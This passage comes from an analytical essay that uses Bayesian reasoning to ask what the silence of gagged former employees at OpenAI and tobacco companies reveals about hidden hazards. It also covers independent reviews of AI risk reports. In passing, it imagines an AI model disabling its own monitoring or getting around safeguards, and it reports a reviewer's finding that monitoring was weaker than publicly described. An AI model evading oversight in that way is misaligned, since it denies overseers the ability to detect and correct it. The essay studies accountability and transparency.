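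Real gags fall somewhere between these two cases. OpenAI's standard exit agreement put the same pressure on everyone who held equity, but Daniel Kokotajlo still refused to sign. Former staff also influence each other without any contract, because many are more willing to complain after others have. For this reason too, the silence of many people is weaker evidence than it would be if each had decided independently.

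The same arithmetic applies when a reader doesn't know whether a gag exists. If the reader thinks a complete gag and no gag are equally likely, they should treat the silence of twenty people as a ratio of about 0.62, which gives an estimate of 21 per cent.

### Learning that a gag exists

In May 2024 many people learned that OpenAI had been gagging former staff, and those who had been reassured by the silence had to revise their views. In the example, a reader who thought the twenty insiders were free to speak would estimate 6 per cent. The reader should return to 30 per cent on learning that a complete gag had bound all of them from the start.

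A reader whose estimate fell from 30 to 6 per cent because insiders were silent should return to 30 per cent on learning that they were under a complete gag. Such a gag makes silence equally certain whether or not the company is hiding something, so the silence should not have reassured the reader. The higher estimate is in a sense bad news about the company, but it reflects no new information about the hazard. Concluding from the gag that the company must be guilty would be the opposite mistake, because the gag gives no reason to go above 30 per cent.

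This result assumes that the contracts silence insiders equally whether the company is dangerous or safe. Silence would count against a company that enforced its contracts only when it had something to hide. If a dangerous company silenced all twenty insiders and a safe one left them free to speak, total silence would be certain under H and 82 per cent likely otherwise. The likelihood ratio would be 1.22, and the estimate would rise to 34 per cent. A company that released its junior staff but kept its best-informed people bound could produce a smaller effect of the same kind. The result also assumes that dangerous companies are no more likely than safe ones to use such contracts, since otherwise the contracts themselves would raise the prior.

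### Praise and accusations from bound people

When a company has forbidden former employees to criticise it, their praise can be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a reporter asks former staff under no such restriction for their overall opinion of their company. At a safe company, 60 per cent praise it, 10 per cent criticise it and the rest decline to comment. At a dangerous company, 20 per cent praise it and 50 per cent criticise it. One person's praise is then three times as likely at the safe company as at the dangerous one, which makes it useful evidence.

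A gag removes criticism, and some would-be critics would say something polite instead of declining to comment. If they all declined, the remaining praise would be as informative as before. If half of them gave praise, 45 per cent of people at the dangerous company and 65 per cent at the safe one would praise their company, a ratio of about 0.69 instead of 0.33. If all of them did, praise would be equally common at both companies and would not help a reader tell them apart.

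A gag can also hide half of a mixed opinion. A researcher who thinks the company has brilliant engineers and reckless managers can praise the engineers but not criticize the managers. The praise is sincere, but readers cannot tell what the researcher left out. Such reassurance can be badly wrong, as it was when Wigand swore in 1994, with a company lawyer in the room, that he knew of no fraud at B&W.

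However, if a gag suppresses true and false accusations in the same proportion, it makes accusations rarer without making any of them less credible. The ratio for one accusation is s(1 − g) divided by f(1 − g). The factor (1 − g) cancels, so the ratio stays at 10.

A lone accusation should persuade readers more when the accuser and their colleagues are under a gag than when they are free to speak, because the gag helps explain the colleagues' silence. Without a gag, the colleagues could have backed the claim and didn't, so one accusation and nineteen silences have a combined likelihood ratio of only about 1.6, which raises the estimate from 30 to 41 per cent. If a gag suppresses nine-tenths of speech, the silence is only weak evidence against the claim. The combined ratio is then about 8.4, and the estimate rises to 78 per cent. A company that answers an accusation by saying nobody else has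 complained is assuming that the colleagues were free to speak.

A gag may suppress true and false claims at different rates. Anyone who expects a lawsuit has a reason to check the facts first, so the threat could deter weak claims more. If it suppressed 90 per cent of true claims and 99 per cent of false ones, an accusation that was 10 times as likely to come from a dangerous company as from a safe one would become 100 times as likely. But a confidentiality agreement can have the opposite effect, because it covers real secrets and a made-up story reveals none. If a contract suppressed 95 per cent of true claims and only half of false ones, accusations would be equally likely from safe and dangerous companies. Accusations that come with documents avoid most of this problem, since readers can judge the documents directly.

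### Arguments from silence

If an insider speaking out would raise a reader's estimate that a hazard exists, then by Bayes's rule silence must lower it, though perhaps only slightly. The popular saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore false as a general claim.

The philosopher Elliott Sober has discussed an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington that shows when silence should not change an estimate. A person fishes in a lake with a net and catches only fish more than ten inches long. If the holes in the net are too big to hold small fish, the catch is no evidence that the lake has none, because it would have looked the same whether or not the lake had small fish. Likewise, under a complete gag, outsiders would hear nothing no matter what insiders knew. Outsiders need to know what could have reached them before they draw a conclusion from what they have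 heard.

Eva and Hartmann (2017) show in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* that, under certain conditions, the lack of a good argument for a claim is itself a good argument against it. One of their examples is a person who sees no good reason to think that leaving a fan on overnight is dangerous. This reasoning seems sensible for fans, because millions of people own them and are free to report fires. It is much weaker for an unreleased AI model, because only a few hundred people may have used it and nearly all of them have signed confidentiality agreements.

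The hardest part in practice is choosing s. Historians face a similar problem when an ancient writer doesn't mention an event. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* explains a method proposed by the philosopher Timothy McGrew, which uses three probabilities: that the writer noticed the event if it happened, that he recorded it if he noticed it, and that the record survived and is known to modern historians if he made one. Multiplying the three gives an approximate chance that historians would have the evidence if the event happened.

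The product of the three figures is often smaller than people expect. Suppose there is an even chance that the event happened. If each figure is 0.9, silence raises the probability that it didn't happen to 79 per cent. If each is 0.67, the probability stays below 60 per cent, although two in three sounds like a fairly good chance at each step.

Before a former employee's account can become public, the employee must learn about the hazard, decide to speak, and get the account published. If half of insiders would learn of a hazard, 40 per cent of those would go to a journalist, and half of their accounts would appear, then s, the chance that a given insider's account becomes public, is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.10. A reader who thinks only about courage, which affects the decision to speak, will overestimate s. Wigand's case shows how the other two steps can fail, since he had never seen BAT's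 Swiss research and CBS withheld his account of what he did know.

Milstead extends the method to silence that passes through two people. The Victorian critic Walter Cassels argued that Papias, an early bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later church historian Eusebius never reports that he did. The strength of this argument depends on six probabilities: that Papias would have noticed the Gospels, that he would have recorded them, that his record would have survived, and the same three for Eusebius. If each is 0.95, the silence raises the chance that Cassels was right from 50 to 79 per cent, but if each is 0.6, the chance barely changes. Most people's knowledge of AI companies is second-hand in the same way. They have not asked any former staff what they know, and have only seen no news report of someone else doing so.

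Milstead treats the chance of silence as close to 1 if the event never happened. That assumption suits ancient history better than a modern company, where a disgruntled employee may invent or exaggerate a danger, so the formula above includes f. When f is larger, people who leave a safe company break the silence more often, which makes silence less reassuring and each accusation much less convincing.

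Dyck and colleagues estimate that about a third of corporate frauds come to light, and that figure can replace s and n together as a rough check on the invented numbers. If hidden hazards surfaced as often and false alarms were negligible, silence would have a likelihood ratio of 0.67 and would lower a 30 per cent estimate to 22 per cent. The one-third figure covers discovery by anyone, including auditors and reporters, so the silence of insiders alone would lower the estimate by less.

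### When silence invites suspicion

In one economic theory, buyers assume the worst of sellers who stay silent. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it to buyers for free. Suppose companies each have a verified safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. If they all kept quiet, buyers would assume an average score of 50, so a company with a score of 90 would gain by publishing. Once every company above 50 had published, buyers would assume that the rest averaged 25, so a company with a score of 40 would publish as well. This continues until only the company with the worst score has any reason to stay silent, so buyers assume that any silent company has that score.

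The argument needs strong conditions. Buyers must know that the company has a score, can prove it, and can publish it at no cost. In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, a company sometimes has no information and cannot prove that it has none. Buyers who hear nothing can't tell such a company from one with a bad score, so companies with bad scores can hide by staying silent.

If half of the companies have no score, those with scores below about 41 stay silent, and buyers treat every silent company as if it had a score of 41, only a little below the average of 50. If just one company in ten has no score, the figure drops to 24. Buyers are therefore more suspicious of silence when fewer companies have an innocent reason for it.

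A gag agreement gives former staff an innocent explanation for silence, of the kind Dye described. Someone who cannot lawfully speak should not look worse for staying silent. Even former staff who are free to speak do not fit Grossman and Milgrom's model well, because most people who leave a safe company gain little by saying it is safe.

The theory fits the company better. A company controls its own test results and could publish them or let its staff describe them. When it does neither, readers can reasonably wonder why, but they should also consider the ordinary reasons. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it "could be useful to malicious actors, or is commercially sensitive". That is plausible, but it would be equally true whether a company's results were good or bad, so outsiders face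 Dye's problem. They should be somewhat suspicious of missing results, and more so when the company could easily publish a result without helping an attacker or a competitor.

### "Someone would have broken the contract"

Many people doubt that a contract could keep twenty people quiet about a coming catastrophe, since surely at least one would accept a lawsuit to save thousands of lives. This is a good objection, and the formula can account for it because a graver hazard should raise s and lower g. If both are 0.5, each of the twenty insiders has a one in four chance of speaking despite the gag. The chance that all of them would stay silent is then about 0.3 per cent, and the reader's estimate falls from 30 per cent to well under 1 per cent.

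Silence gives reassurance about some dangers, even under a gag. If twenty engineers all knew that a product was about to kill thousands of people, one of them would almost certainly say so. The same is unlikely to hold for a danger that few people know about or that insiders disagree about.

With the same generous figures but only three people who know, the estimate falls to 16 per cent. A safety team of three is not unusual for a specialised test. Uncertainty probably matters even more. An engineer who sees a worrying result may think it has a 5 per cent chance of leading to disaster, while a manager she respects thinks the chance is close to zero. To speak out, she would have to risk her savings on a judgment that her colleagues might not support, so s is much lower than it would be for a certain catastrophe.

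The objection that someone would have spoken also leaves out time, because it doesn't distinguish between speaking by now and speaking eventually. If each year brings a 5 per cent chance that somebody reveals a secret, the same people under the same contracts have a 14 per cent chance of revealing it within three years and a 79 per cent chance within thirty. The tobacco industry's knowledge of nicotine did come out, partly because Merrell Williams took B&W's papers, but some of it was about thirty years old by then, and cigarettes had been killing people on an enormous scale throughout. Victor DeNoble, who had spoken at two scientific meetings in defiance of Philip Morris, then waited more than seven years to speak again.

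Former staff, including the kind of expert outsiders hope to hear from, can keep their word for reasons that have little to do with fear of a lawsuit. In a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a signer of the exit agreement who now works at the evaluation group METR, apparently its co-founder Beth Barnes, said that money had never affected her decisions. She wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. She had also assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought criticism was held back more by confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over people's careers and colleagues, and researchers' wish to stay neutral.

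Another problem with the objection is that insiders at AI companies in 2026 have not been silent. Named researchers have resigned with warnings about the whole field, and anonymous ones have told reporters that unreleased models are hard to control. But outsiders lack detailed, checkable evidence about particular models. General warnings do not provide it, nor do they show that the people who gave them were free to say more. A reader should therefore state H narrowly, such as "this company's newest model has disabled its own monitoring", and ask who could have known that and what their contracts let them say about it.

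### Statements of being unbound

Silence becomes more informative when outsiders know who is free to break it. In 2024, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed that former staff without a non-disparagement agreement should say so publicly. The name comes from the "warrant canary", a statement on a company's website that it has never received a secret government order for customer data. If the company receives one, it removes the statement, and users can infer what happened without being told.

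The proposal depends on most of the former employees who are free to speak saying so. If Bob and Joe say they are free and Alice says nothing, her silence suggests that she may still be bound. Suppose one former employee in ten is still bound. If 80 per cent of the free ones announce it, a person who says nothing has a 36 per cent chance of being bound. If 1 per cent announce it, that chance is barely above 10 per cent, so silence is almost no evidence. OpenAI was close to the second case. The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the company's agreements, and found only five who had publicly reported a release.

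The secrecy clause was one reason for the low number. Someone who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 commented under the post that the release email had not mentioned the promise to keep the agreement secret. This person feared that even saying "I used to be bound" would break that promise, so they wrote back to ask for permission. They spoke publicly only after receiving it, and others may not have asked.

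Another commenter doubted that the method would last. Warrant canaries work in the United States because the government has less power to compel lies than to compel silence, but a private contract can require speech. A future exit agreement might oblige signers to say that they are free to speak. The commenter thought a court might refuse to enforce such a term, and it would be very unusual for a company to put one in writing.

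A useful statement should mention confidentiality as well as non-disparagement, because someone who is free to criticise may still be barred from describing a failed test.

### Full releases

A release lowers g, but the people it frees may still say nothing. With twenty insiders silent under a gag that suppresses 90 per cent of their speech, the estimate is 26 per cent. If a release removes the gag completely and they stay silent after a fair chance to speak, the estimate falls to 6 per cent. This gives a safe company a reason to release people, because only a safe company can expect to benefit from their silence afterwards.

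Few releases are that complete. OpenAI's email to the METR employee released her from two provisions, while another former employee was told that OpenAI did not intend to enforce the agreement. She noted that the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, so the legal effect of an email was unclear. A full release would cover confidential information about hazards, be signed by both sides, and come with a public count of the people who received it. Even then, informal pressure would remain. If it alone suppressed half of what people would otherwise say, their continued silence would lower the estimate to 15 per cent.

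### Sworn testimony and anonymous surveys

People who would never volunteer information may answer a direct question, especially under oath. Suppose an investigator asks three people who would know whether they have seen evidence of a grave hidden hazard. If each has a 70 per cent chance of answering yes when the hazard exists, and a 1 per cent chance when it doesn't, three answers of "no" lower a 30 per cent estimate to about 1 per cent. That is more reassuring than the silence of twenty insiders who are free to speak but haven't been asked.

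The questions have to be specific, and the public has to learn the answers. "Is the company committed to safety?" invites an opinion, while "Has any model disabled its monitoring since June?" calls for a factual answer that someone could later disprove. Outsiders learn nothing from private testimony until the agency that took it acts or publishes.

A survey can reach many more people, provided that they believe it is anonymous. One solution is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. In a simple version, each person is asked whether they know of a hazard and tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer yes regardless, and those who get tails answer honestly. A single yes therefore doesn't show that the person knows of a hazard, but the total can be used to estimate how many people do. Among 500 people, about 250 would answer yes if nobody knew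 of a hazard, and about 275 if a tenth of them did. Chance alone would typically shift the total by about 11, so a result of 275 would be suggestive but not conclusive. The method would be useless with only 20 people.

In her comment, the METR employee recommends an idea from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that works on a similar principle. A company would mark certain public statements as "underlined", and its staff could anonymously attach caveats or contradictions that everyone would see beside the statement. She thought it would suit a promise to stop development at a certain level of capability until safeguards were ready. If staff trusted the system and used it for small corrections, the absence of caveats on a promise would be fairly good evidence that the company was keeping it, but it would show nothing if nobody had ever used the system.

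### Reviewers who have seen the withheld evidence

A reviewer can read confidential evidence and tell the public whether it makes a risk look higher or lower, without revealing the evidence itself. METR did this in October 2026, after reading the internal version of Anthropic's report on the risks from its own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, though they described this as a best guess. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

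Readers could not see the examples, but they no longer had to guess whether the missing material was reassuring. A reader who had thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the monitoring was inadequate, and who considered METR three times as likely to write this if it was inadequate as if it was adequate, should raise that estimate to 56 per cent. Without METR's statement, the same reader would have known only that Anthropic had withheld something, possibly for ordinary reasons.

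Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing, that its feedback led only to minor edits, and that none of their conclusions changed. Anthropic therefore allowed criticism that it could have blocked, which makes the published review more credible. But a veto can hide a whole review, and outsiders would not know to look for it. If reviewers announced each assessment when they began it, outsiders would notice if a report never appeared.

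METR obtained better terms for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's statement that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its central estimate, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and its view that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

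The direction of the withheld evidence was visible here too. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it called an overall factor above two "plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but someone who read only that statement would probably have imagined a lower number.

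A reviewer can also report that nothing important is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. If METR includes such a sentence in every report where it is true, its absence from a report would suggest that important information was redacted.

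All of this moves the reader's trust from the company to the reviewer. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to deserve that trust, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie. She thinks outsiders should not also have to trust evaluators' scientific judgment, so evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Readers could then tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

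When evidence has to stay secret, a reviewer's ties to a company matter more if the reviewer's statement favors the company. A reviewer with friends there might be tempted to say that the withheld evidence is better than it looks. METR said in October that it was worse, so a reader who shares Gyges's doubts has less reason to discount that statement than a reassuring one.

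## What do the tobacco and OpenAI gags show about the companies that used them?

People who learn about a harsh exit contract often reason that a company with nothing to hide would not have needed it. They are treating the contract itself as evidence, regardless of what its signers later say. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely a company is to impose such a contract if it is hiding a hazard than if it is not.

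Ordinary confidentiality agreements are too common to raise much suspicion. In the 2017 survey, 88 per cent of firms used them. If the same share of safe companies uses them, and every company with a hidden hazard does too, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.88, or about 1.14. A reader who saw a 10 per cent chance that a company had a hidden hazard would raise that to about 11 per cent after learning that it used these agreements.

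Rare terms could be stronger evidence. If 2 per cent of safe companies and 6 per cent of dangerous ones used a certain clause, the ratio would be 3, and the same reader's estimate of the chance that the company is dangerous would rise from 10 to 25 per cent. But a rare clause is no evidence of a hazard if dangerous companies use it as seldom as safe ones do. Nobody seems to have measured these rates for the harshest terms that OpenAI and B&W used, so readers have to ask who would want each term and why.

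### What a contract shows about corporate belief

A gag agreement can show, at most, what someone at the company believed when they wrote it or decided to use it. If a lawyer adapted a standard form without knowing about any test results, the contract is not evidence of what the tests found.

OpenAI's exit agreements look more like standard forms than a response to a particular danger. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the company had asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it since at least 2017, when it was a nonprofit laboratory with no commercial product. A former employee from that period said the early agreement carried no threat to anyone's equity, because staff had none. OpenAI added that threat in 2019. It therefore wanted to prevent criticism years before it built the systems that its researchers later warned about. Managers may still have found the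 old clause convenient once they had more to hide.

At B&W, the lawyers knew much more about the hazard. Brenner reports that they understood how much the company's own research could hurt it in a lawsuit, and that they avoided handing over sensitive papers by shipping them abroad. Kendrick Wells, a company lawyer, suggested telling staff that the aim was "to remove deadwood", and that nobody "should make any notes, memos or lists". People who knew what the research showed had an obvious reason to want Wigand to stay quiet.

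But the shipments are much better evidence of concealment than Wigand's contract. A company with a safe product might well ask a senior scientist to sign a lifelong confidentiality agreement. It would have far less reason to send health research overseas and mislead its own staff about why.

### Do the unusual terms show more?

A lifelong term is weaker evidence that a company has something to hide than it sounds. A trade secret can stay valuable for decades, so a company has an innocent reason to want confidentiality without an end date. A lifelong ban on criticism is harder to justify, but Google DeepMind put one in contracts that staff signed on joining. The nicotine researcher Victor DeNoble signed his lifelong confidentiality agreement with Philip Morris before he had run any experiments there. A term that every recruit signs cannot be a response to what one of them has discovered, although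 a company that expected unwelcome discoveries might want it as a precaution.

Companies often keep an agreement secret so that the next claimant won't know what the last one received. OpenAI did not have that reason, because its General Release offered no new payment. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* points out that secrecy kept many current employees from realising what they would have to sign when they left. Someone may therefore have expected the terms to embarrass the company. Alternatively, a lawyer may have copied the secrecy clause from a form for settling disputes. It covers the "monetary settlement amount of this Agreement", an odd phrase in a contract with no settlement payment.

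The nearest evidence on financial leverage comes from accounting fraud. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied the stock options that companies gave to ordinary staff. An option lets an employee buy shares later at a fixed price, so its holder loses money if a scandal brings the share price down. Fortune (2017) gives the main figures, which cover 663 firms that faced litigation over their accounts between 1996 and 2011:

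- During the alleged misreporting, these firms granted 14 per cent more options than firms that nobody had accused.
- Their rate of granting options fell by 32 per cent after the misreporting stopped.
- Firms that no insider reported had granted 78 per cent more options than firms that whistleblowers exposed.

The 14 per cent difference is the most relevant to whether a company's leverage over its staff is a sign that it has a secret, but that difference is small. Companies vary so much in how they pay people that an outsider could not use it to pick out the dishonest ones. The 78 per cent difference suggests that equity helps to keep staff quiet when there is something to report.

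Both results are open to dispute. A published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, calls the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. Fast-growing companies, for instance, might grant more options and also face more pressure to exaggerate their profits.

The study also looked at companies that gave employees something extra for their silence. B&W and OpenAI instead threatened to withhold what people had already earned, which is harsher but cheaper. A company that pays a large sum for silence must value it highly, but OpenAI's threat cost it almost nothing as long as nearly everyone signed and nobody talked about it.

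Lawsuits are expensive and draw attention to the accusation, so a company that sues presumably cares a good deal about stopping the speaker. It may not be protecting a secret, though. B&W first sued Wigand for talking about his own pay or severance terms. Meta's case against its former executive Sarah Wynn-Williams concerns a memoir that anyone can buy. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* that the publisher may still promote the book, although Wynn-Williams may not. Her lawyers say Meta monitors her public appearances, including those unrelated to the book. Meta cannot make the book's accusations secret again, so it is probably trying to limit publicity, enforce its contract or discourage others.

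A gag is most suspicious when a company writes it for someone who knows something specific, because a company with nothing to hide would rarely be in a position to write one for such a person. In 2016 the SEC, the American financial regulator, settled a case against the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev. The company had dismissed an employee who was helping the SEC investigate its compliance with a foreign-bribery law, and then made a separation agreement that set a $250,000 penalty for breaking confidentiality. The employee stopped cooperating with the SEC after that.

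Wigand's second agreement was also written specifically for him, but B&W demanded it after he had talked about his employment terms, so the company's motive is less clear. OpenAI gave its standard exit papers to everyone who held equity.

These features may not be independent pieces of evidence. If a lifelong term, a secrecy clause and a threat to equity each had a ratio of 2, multiplying the ratios would give 8 and raise an estimate of 10 per cent to 47 per cent. But one lawyer may have put all three into the same form. They would then be evidence of a single decision, and a ratio of 2 would raise the estimate only to 18 per cent.

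### The two cases side by side

| | Brown & Williamson | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who was bound | Wigand, by an agreement written for him | Possibly more than 500 former staff, by a standard form |
| What the contracts covered | Information and criticism | Information and, until May 2024, criticism |
| Leverage | Severance pay and health insurance | Vested equity and the chance to sell it |
| Enforcement | The company sued Wigand twice | No known lawsuit, and OpenAI says it never cancelled vested equity |
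| Who else it affected | CBS, which withheld an interview | Possibly regulators and safety evaluators who used to work at OpenAI |
| How the facts emerged | Leaked company papers, leaked testimony and a delayed broadcast | One man's refusal to sign, then leaked contracts |
| What executives said about the danger | They denied that nicotine was addictive | They warn that AI could cause a catastrophe |

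B&W wanted one well-informed man to keep quiet, while OpenAI collected promises from hundreds of people, many of whom may have known nothing about a failed safety test. A company worried about its general reputation would seek promises that widely. But those promises would also cover the few people who did know of a hazard, so the number of signers doesn't show whether the company wanted to protect its reputation or hide a hazard.

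Some people who may have signed OpenAI's agreement later took jobs evaluating AI companies. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed former staff in senior jobs at government AI safety institutes and independent evaluators, and argued that the public could not easily trust people to assess a company they had promised not to criticise. Several of those it first named replied that they had never signed. One commenter thought such people avoid attacking companies anyway, to look impartial. Both points weaken the argument, but a hidden promise not to criticise could still make an evaluator's mild verdict look more independent than it was.

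Secret tobacco industry documents showed what the companies had known about their product. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016) reports that a tobacco researcher received a few thousand of them in 1994, and that the industry's settlement with 46 states released millions more from 1998. The papers about OpenAI's contracts that Vox published in 2024 showed how the company had kept people quiet, but not whether those people had anything alarming to say about its models.

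### Denying the danger and announcing it

The largest difference between the tobacco and OpenAI cases is what company leaders said publicly about the dangers, and it changes what an insider could reveal. Tobacco executives denied under oath in 1994 that nicotine was addictive. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

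Wigand could contradict his former chief executive in one sentence by saying that people at B&W knew nicotine was addictive. An OpenAI researcher who says that AI might kill everyone is repeating something the company's chief executive has endorsed. AI companies therefore do not need gag agreements to hide the general danger. If their former staff are keeping quiet about something important, it is probably more specific:

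- **Incidents.** In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Platformer noted that this was his only specific complaint in a New York Times article, and that Microsoft denied it.
- **Capabilities.** A company may have an unreleased model that can do much more than its public ones, or that can get around its own safeguards.
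- **Internal risk estimates.** An executive who says that a catastrophe is possible could privately put the chance at 1 per cent or at 30 per cent.
- **Safety practice.** A company may have skipped a test, ignored its own rules or left a model poorly guarded. William Saunders answered "no comment" when asked why he had resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, seven months before he told the Senate about its weak security.

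People who are free to criticise a company may still not give details. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, was not bound by its exit agreement. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* quotes her public call for better decision-making, accountability and "policy enforcement" at the company. She said her worries were not "narrow, speculative, or disconnected", but the statements Gizmodo quotes describe no particular failure. Readers could not tell whether a confidentiality agreement stopped her from giving examples or she chose not to.

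The executives' warnings are some reason to trust AI companies more than tobacco companies. A tobacco executive who admitted the danger would have given smokers evidence to use in lawsuits, and AI executives have publicly acknowledged danger anyway. But the warnings also make AI sound powerful, which can help a company raise money, and a company that issues them can still give false reassurance about a particular product. Anthropic has said that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. An insider with contrary evidence could contradict a statement like that as directly as Wigand contradicted B&W.

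### "Thousands of insiders would have told us"

A common argument is that AI companies could not be hiding a grave danger, because somebody would have revealed it by now. The companies employ thousands of people, many of whom joined out of concern about the technology, and they tend to speak up. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left their jobs within about a week in February 2026.

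The tobacco industry is a good test of this because its staff kept quiet about a real hazard for some 30 years. When CBS finally broadcast Wigand's interview, Mike Wallace introduced him as the highest-ranking executive ever to reveal what went on at the top of a tobacco company. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* concludes that the industry's disinformation significantly delayed efforts to deal with the harm from tobacco.

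A large workforce did not prevent this, partly because few employees saw the important research. Even Wigand had not known about the parent company's Swiss studies. Employees who did know something had ordinary reasons to be careful. Wigand told Brenner that B&W's toxicologist, Scott Appleton, refused to write a memo backing Wigand's objection to the flavouring coumarin. Brenner suggests that Appleton may have feared for his job. Both men still worked at B&W, so it did not take an exit agreement to discourage him.

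The comparison between tobacco and AI companies has limits. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, and in 1988 that nicotine is addictive. A tobacco chemist who stayed silent in 1990 could tell himself that the public already knew the main facts, and that he was only withholding proof of what his employer knew. An AI engineer who had discovered an entirely new danger would not have that excuse. AI companies have also hired many people specifically to look for dangers, and some of them have given up a lot of money to speak.

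For these reasons, AI insiders are probably more likely to speak up than tobacco insiders were. But that gives little assurance that a failed test would come out if only a few people knew about it. Those few might reassure themselves, as the tobacco chemist could, that the public has already been warned, since their chief executive has said publicly that AI is dangerous.

### "Nobody gags people without something to hide"

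Every company has something to hide, which weakens the opposite argument, that the contracts are close to a confession. A broad gag agreement covers a lethal hazard, but it also covers an unreleased product, a bitter quarrel, a discrimination claim or an unpopular boss, and managers may want to keep any of these quiet.

The SEC's cases show that companies often use improper gag terms when they have no known danger to hide. In September 2024 the SEC settled with seven companies whose contracts could have discouraged reports to the agency. Dunshee (2024), in *Enforcement*, reports that the penalties ran from $19,500 to $1.4 million. The SEC knew of no case in which the companies had enforced the terms or an affected employee had declined to speak to the agency. Like the terms at Monolith Resources, some of these only made employees give up rewards for reporting. However, the SEC was examining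 contracts and had no reason to search these companies for hidden hazards.

Innocent explanations fit much of what happened at the AI companies too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all used non-disparagement terms, although they have different models and different attitudes to safety. Similar habits among technology companies' lawyers would explain this more simply than three secrets would. OpenAI also gave up its non-disparagement clause within days of the first Vox report, which would have been risky if the clause had been protecting a terrible secret. That is only slightly reassuring, because the company kept the confidentiality agreements that would cover such a secret.

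The contracts are better evidence of how a company treats its critics. OpenAI was willing to put people's savings at risk to prevent criticism, and outsiders who learned this could reasonably trust its other assurances less. A company that discourages criticism may also hear less of it, and its managers could then miss a danger they would have wanted to fix. A gag agreement might therefore help create a hazard even if nobody wrote it to hide one.

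### Why the tobacco case cannot supply a base rate

Wigand's story is not good evidence that harsh gag agreements usually hide something terrible. His agreement is famous because the hazard was real and the truth came out. If cigarettes had been harmless, an equally harsh agreement would not have become the subject of a film.

Suppose that 1,000 companies use lifelong gag agreements, 20 of them are hiding a grave hazard, and reporters eventually expose five of the 20. People who have heard only of those five will think that such agreements always hide a hazard, when 2 per cent of the companies are hiding one. Counting only the five exposed hazards among all 1,000 companies gives 0.5 per cent, which is too low.

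To tell whether the contracts are a warning sign, a researcher would need to compare the correct figure of 2 per cent with how often companies without lifelong gags hide hazards. If that rate is also 2 per cent, the contracts are no evidence that a company is hiding a hazard.

In a fair test, researchers would choose companies by their contracts, before anyone knew whether the companies had hidden serious hazards. They could take the firms that the SEC has penalised for gag terms, match each with a similar firm that had less restrictive contracts, and count the serious hazards that came to light at both over the next 20 years. The comparison would still miss any hazards that stayed secret, and the penalties might change how the firms behaved.

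The tobacco companies are also unusual because they have had to open their records to outsiders on a scale that hardly any other industry has. Smith and McDaniel describe more than 20 years of research in those documents, which exposed many previously undetected activities. If a company with a lifelong gag agreement appears to have no dark secret, there may be none, or nobody may have been able to look.
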